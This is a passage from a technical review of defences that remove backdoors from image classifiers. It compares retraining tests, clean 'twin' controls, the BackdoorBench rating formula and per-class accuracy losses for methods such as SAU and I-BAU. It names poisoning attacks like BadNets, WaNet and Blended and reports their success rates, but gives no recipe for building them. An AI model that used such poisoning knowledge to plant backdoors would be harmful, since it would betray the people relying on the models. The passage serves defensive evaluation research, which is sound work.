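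BI-BAU's resistance to retraining also varies. On Tiny ImageNet, its average attack success rate (ASR) after retraining was 31.91% when the target was unknown, and SIG's ASR returned to 96.72%. On the vision transformer, BadNets' ASR rose from 3.30% to 54.98%. Brief retraining on CIFAR-10 also partly restored the SIG backdoor, raising its ASR from 0.46% to 33.77%.

The results with real triggers show a more basic problem with the test, which probably measures how quickly a model can learn a trigger from a few examples as well as what remains of the backdoor. After repair with real triggers, retraining raised Refool's ASR from 2.60% to 70.80% and SSBA's from zero to 26.10%. These two attacks account for nearly all of the 10.04% average. After repair with BI-BAU's adversarial examples, the same retraining brought Refool's ASR to only 11.60%. If the test measured only what remains of a backdoor,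 this difference would mean that adversarial examples removed Refool far more thoroughly than its own triggered images did, which is possible.

A clean model is the natural control, because any backdoor it acquires during retraining must be new. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models strongly resisted the same kind of retraining, which supports their view that some of the backdoor remains in the defended models. But their results for the ten attacks include no clean model, so a reader cannot tell how much of each trigger's gain would have occurred without an earlier backdoor. A stricter control would be a clean model that had been through the same defence, since the defence may make a network easier or harder to retrain.

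The test with new perturbations avoids retraining, but a perturbation can succeed without a backdoor, because small perturbations can fool clean networks too. Zhu and colleagues chose settings to limit success on clean models. The success rate after unlearning with the real trigger was only 1.47%, which suggests that these settings worked, because that unlearning does not train the model to resist adversarial perturbations in general.

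The results differ again when measured by activation similarity. SAU's models averaged 0.12 and BI-BAU's 0.11, about the same as a clean model's 0.12. Either this measure misses the part of the backdoor that retraining brings back, or the retraining test overstates how much is left.

The 2026 figures also need caution because the paper's results do not always agree. For BTI-DBF on Blended, one CIFAR-10 table gives an ASR of 5.60% and another gives 82.60%. Clean accuracy also differs, at 83.57% and 88.87%, so these may be separate runs. For BI-BAU with an unknown target, the ASR for SIG on Tiny ImageNet is 8.50% in one place and 26.57% in another. In the re-activation results for BI-BAU with a known target, SIG and Narcissus have the same accuracy and ASR before retraining, which looks like a copying error. The text also gives an ASR of 80.88% for Narcissus after BTI-DBF, but the table lists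 that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.44% for BTI-DBF.

Differences of a few points between defences in this paper therefore mean little, and even a large difference on one attack may not be reliable. The gap between SAU and BI-BAU after retraining is more reliable because it averages 65 points on CIFAR-10 and 54 on Tiny ImageNet, and appears in all ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

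## How much of the lost accuracy is the price of removal

Nearly every defence covered so far lowers clean accuracy, and papers usually present the loss as a consequence of removing the backdoor. Wei and colleagues blame it partly on adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues blame the overlap between backdoor features and ordinary ones. But adversarial fine-tuning on a few thousand images might lower the accuracy of any network. Applying the same defence to a network that never had a backdoor would show how much of the loss occurs anyway.

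### Repairing a model that has no backdoor

Few researchers run this test. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. They recommend that every paper report this effect.

They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. On CIFAR-100, models repaired with I-BAU averaged 38.2% clean accuracy when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, and 39.6% with no poison. Clean models without any defence averaged about 80%. I-BAU therefore roughly halved accuracy whether or not there was a backdoor. With AIBD, the relabelling method of Yin and colleagues, accuracy without poison was only 3.6%, although the method had lowered accuracy by less than two points in their own CIFAR-10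 tests.

These losses are probably larger than a careful defender would see. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings on every dataset, which they acknowledge may underrate some defences. Any losses caused by unsuitable settings are not a result of removing the backdoor itself.

Another weakness of the literature is its reliance on single runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied a lot for more than half of them.

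### Subtracting the loss of a clean twin

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, which they call TARE after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. It works as follows:

1. Train a backdoored model in the usual way.
2. Train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with almost no poisoned images.
3. Check that the trigger works on less than 5% of images in the twin.
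4. Apply the same defence to both models and measure how much clean accuracy each one loses. The twin's loss is the tare.

BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's training set must contain at least one poisoned image. For BadNets, it contains ten out of 50,000, which is too few to plant a backdoor. For Blended, ten images gave the trigger a success rate of about 13%, so Xu and colleagues used a single image instead.

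The table shows the average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 over eleven seeds. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's attention maps.

| Defence | Loss of the backdoored model | Loss of the twin | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
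| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

For SAU, the remainder is $1.39-2.70=-1.31$ percentage points. If this were the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, removal would have saved accuracy, which makes little sense. A better explanation is that the twins lost more because they started higher. They fell from 93.71% to 91.01%, while the backdoored models fell from 91.64% to 90.25%, so SAU brought both to nearly the same accuracy.

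A fair comparison needs a clean model that starts with the same accuracy as the backdoored one, and Xu and colleagues found that the result depends on how they lower the clean model's accuracy. Comparing only the final accuracies, which differ by 0.76 points for SAU and 0.21 for I-BAU, would attribute the damage done by the poisoning itself to the defence.

The researchers lowered the starting accuracy of models without backdoors in two ways. They trained some on data with a few random wrong labels and others on fewer images, then applied fine-tuning and pruning. Models that started 1.21 points below their twins because of wrong labels lost 0.65 points less accuracy than the twins did. Models that started 1.12 points lower because of missing data lost 0.25 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A lower starting accuracy can therefore produce a negative remainder even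 without a backdoor, but it does not always.

Extrapolating the two results to the 2.06-point gap in the main experiment gives −1.14 and +0.41. Subtracting these from SAU's remainder leaves −0.17 or −1.72, and subtracting them from plain fine-tuning's leaves 2.02 or 0.47. In the smaller experiments, poisoned models behaved more like the models trained on fewer images, in that the defences did not close their gap to the twins. But the effect of a low starting accuracy depends on its cause as well as its size, so Xu and colleagues apply neither correction and do not treat the remainder as the accuracy lost to removal. The extrapolation is also rough, because it comes from a different experimental setup that did not include SAU or I-BAU.

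The twins' losses need no such correction. With SAU and I-BAU, the twins lost more accuracy than the backdoored models did, so the losses from these defences on BadNets are not evidence that removing a backdoor itself lowers accuracy. Results were similar for the Blended twins, which lost 3.06 points with SAU and 4.95 with I-BAU. By contrast, plain fine-tuning barely lowered the BadNets twins' accuracy, so most of the one-point loss it caused in the backdoored model depended in some way on the poisoning.

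The accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate experiment on models without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore hard to compare between papers that give the defender different amounts of data.

### Backdoored models that were never fully trained

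On WaNet, the twins' accuracy losses nearly disappear. I-BAU lowered their accuracy by 0.23 points (95% interval ±0.53) and SAU raised it by 0.15 points (±0.62), but both intervals include zero. Plain fine-tuning raised it by 1.99 points.

Xu and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training usually ends with small steps so that the weights can settle. BackdoorBench trains most backdoored models for 100 epochs and lowers the learning rate gradually. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, it schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. It kept this schedule from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, long enough for the reductions to take effect.

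To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows how fine-tuning on clean images then affected the twins.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before (%) | Change after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant (benchmark default) | 91.50 | +1.99 |
| WaNet | Lowered | 94.18 | −0.51 |
| BadNets | Lowered (benchmark default) | 93.71 | −0.13 |
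| BadNets | Constant | 91.09 | +2.29 |

Whichever attack the twins came from, fine-tuning improved those trained at a constant learning rate, because they needed more training, and slightly harmed the others. Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation produced the same pattern, as did fine-tuning on a VGG19 network.

The schedule also explains SAU's result on WaNet. SAU tends to bring CIFAR-10 models of this type to an accuracy of about 91.4%, whatever their starting accuracy. The unfinished WaNet twins were already near that level, so they lost almost no accuracy. I-BAU does not bring models to a common level. It left the BadNets twins at 88.0% and the WaNet twins at 91.3%, even though the BadNets twins were better trained. Xu and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and I-BAU's results also vary considerably from run to run.

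SAU's average loss on CIFAR-10 in the 2023 tests described earlier was only 0.6 points, partly because accuracy rose on WaNet and Input-Aware. Wei and colleagues had mostly used BackdoorBench's settings, so at least part of those gains probably came from finishing the models' training. Comparisons between defences on the same attack are more reliable because every defence starts from the same model, so the training schedule cannot explain SAU's advantage over I-BAU on a single attack.

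Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and found two whose claims to lose no accuracy depended on these unfinished models. They reran both methods on pairs of models backdoored with WaNet. Both methods raised accuracy in the models trained at a constant learning rate and lowered it in those trained with the normal decreasing rate.

### A rating that ignores gains

BackdoorBench combines ASR and clean accuracy in a single score, the defence effectiveness rating:

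$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1\big].$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%, and one that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 100%.

In the 2023 tests of SAU on BadNets, the ASR fell from 95.03% to 1.53% and clean accuracy from 91.32% to 89.31%. The two falls are 0.9350 and 0.0201, so the rating is

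$$\tfrac12\,(0.9350-0.0201+1)=0.957,$$

which matches the published 95.74%.

On WaNet, SAU raised accuracy, so $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ was negative and the formula replaced it with zero. Suppose, in round numbers, that a repair lowers the ASR from 90% to 1% and raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. The rating is $\tfrac12(0.89-0+1)=94.5\%$, the same as if accuracy had not changed. With a normal training schedule, the backdoored WaNet model would have started at about 92.7%. A repair ending at the same 91% would then count as a 1.7-point loss and be rated 93.7%. The repair of the poorly trained model therefore gets a higher rating, even though both repaired models are equally accurate.

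A difference of less than one point matters because successful defences often differ by no more than that. In the BadNets experiment by Xu and colleagues, all eight defences lowered the ASR by 93 to 95 points, so their ranking depended mostly on accuracy. Xu and colleagues also calculated ratings for five defences from BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 results. The rating formula counted a gain in accuracy as zero in 13 of 15 cases with the three unfinished attacks, and in none of 25 cases with five normally trained attacks.

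The rating also leaves out recovery accuracy and re-activation tests, so a model can score close to 100% even if it misclassifies most triggered images or its backdoor returns after brief retraining.

### Losses that the average hides

Even when measured correctly, overall accuracy can barely change when a network gets much worse at one class. If a network has 100 equally common classes and loses 30 points of accuracy on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, and gains on other classes can offset that drop.

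Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the loss separately for each class. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the loss is

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

They report the largest of these losses and the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. They compared models from several stages of each repair and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 10%. The results therefore show each defence near its best by the usual metrics, but a real defender could not choose this way because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

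The table gives some of their results for I-BAU, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss, worst fifth of classes | Loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | −2.28 | 7.37 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | −0.69 | 15.88 | 29.50 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | +0.74 | 4.25 | 16.39 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

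On GTSRB, I-BAU seemed to improve the Input-Aware model slightly, but the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on one type of traffic sign. In a car, that loss could matter more than the average accuracy.

Some of the worst-class losses are due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so per-class accuracy is noisy, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad even after a harmless repair. Plain fine-tuning of the BadNets model lowered overall accuracy by 0.58 points and worst-class accuracy by 13.67. I-BAU's losses are much larger, and the average over the worst fifth of classes is less sensitive to a single unlucky class.

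The losses by class are also a clue to their cause. Pruning the neurons that push images towards the target label might make the network worse at recognising real members of that class. This seems to have happened with Adversarial Neuron Pruning. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the target class lost 15.53 points. With ten equal classes, that lowers overall accuracy by 1.55 points, more than the whole net loss of 1.20. With I-BAU, the target class lost only 3.50 points, which explains 0.35 of the 2.28-point overall loss, so most of the damage was to classes that had no special connection to the backdoor.

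This agrees with the twin experiment, where Adversarial Neuron Pruning had the largest positive remainder in the table and I-BAU the most negative. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence that Song and colleagues report, the target class was never the worst affected. Song and colleagues did not test SAU, and their main experiments start only from backdoored models, so they cannot show which classes would have suffered in a clean one.

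### When the defender does not know whether there is a backdoor

Published losses describe a defender who already knows that the model has a backdoor. Someone who has downloaded a model usually does not know. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss of accuracy is

$$p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}} .$$

If a network has a 10% chance of containing a BadNets backdoor, SAU would lower its accuracy by an average of $0.1\times1.39+0.9\times2.70=2.57$ points. This is almost twice the 1.39-point loss on a backdoored network, which is the kind of figure usually published. I-BAU would lower accuracy by an average of 5.52 points and plain fine-tuning by 0.22.

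The probability that a model has a backdoor can also change which defence is expected to lose less accuracy. SAU lost less than Neural Attention Distillation on the backdoored BadNets models (1.39 points against 2.10), but much more on the twins (2.70 against 0.33). By the formula, SAU has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a backdoor is above 77%. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals on BadNets, but none on WaNet or Blended that held up statistically, and they had not planned this analysis in advance.

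However, repairs that lose little accuracy offer less protection. Plain fine-tuning removed BadNets in all eleven runs, but on Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojan (an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies), fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation together succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts. SAU removed Blended in four of eight runs and I-BAU removed it in five. A defender who expects only a simple patch as the trigger can repair the model with almost no loss of accuracy. Protecting against a wider range of triggers is likely to lower accuracy by several points, and most of the time the model will have had no backdoor.

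Testing for a backdoor first would avoid some of that loss, but detectors make mistakes. In the BackdoorBench experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged eight of the eleven BadNets models and five of their eleven clean counterparts. Repairing those five clean models lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.71 points. In a separate implementation by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged all 14 backdoored models and 4 of 14 clean ones.

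The defender can measure the overall drop in accuracy by holding back part of the clean set and testing the model on it before and after the repair. Damage to a single class is much harder to detect. A 5% clean set for CIFAR-100 has 25 images per class, so holding back a fifth of it leaves five per class for testing. A drop of 29 percentage points in one class would then mean only one or two more errors, which the defender could not tell from chance.
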